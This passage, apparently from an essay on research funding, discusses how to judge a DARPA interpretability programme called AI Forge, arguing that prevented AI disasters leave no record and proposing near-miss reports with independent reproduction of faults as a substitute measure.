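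DARPA says it will also judge AI Forge by whether it creates a lasting partnership between government, companies and universities, with shared tools and standards. Evaluators can count the members and the tools, but they cannot observe what would have happened without AI Forge. They would also find it hard to trace what students trained with the money achieve ten years later.

A prevented disaster leaves no record. If interpretability research halved the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the research had worked, and a single disaster would not prove that it had failed.

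Near misses are the closest substitute for a count of prevented disasters. A funder could record each case in which an interpretability tool led a developer to a serious fault before release, and independent investigators could try to reproduce the fault in a copy of the unrepaired model. Reproducing it would confirm that the fault was real, but not that it would have caused a disaster or that ordinary tests would have failed to catch it later.
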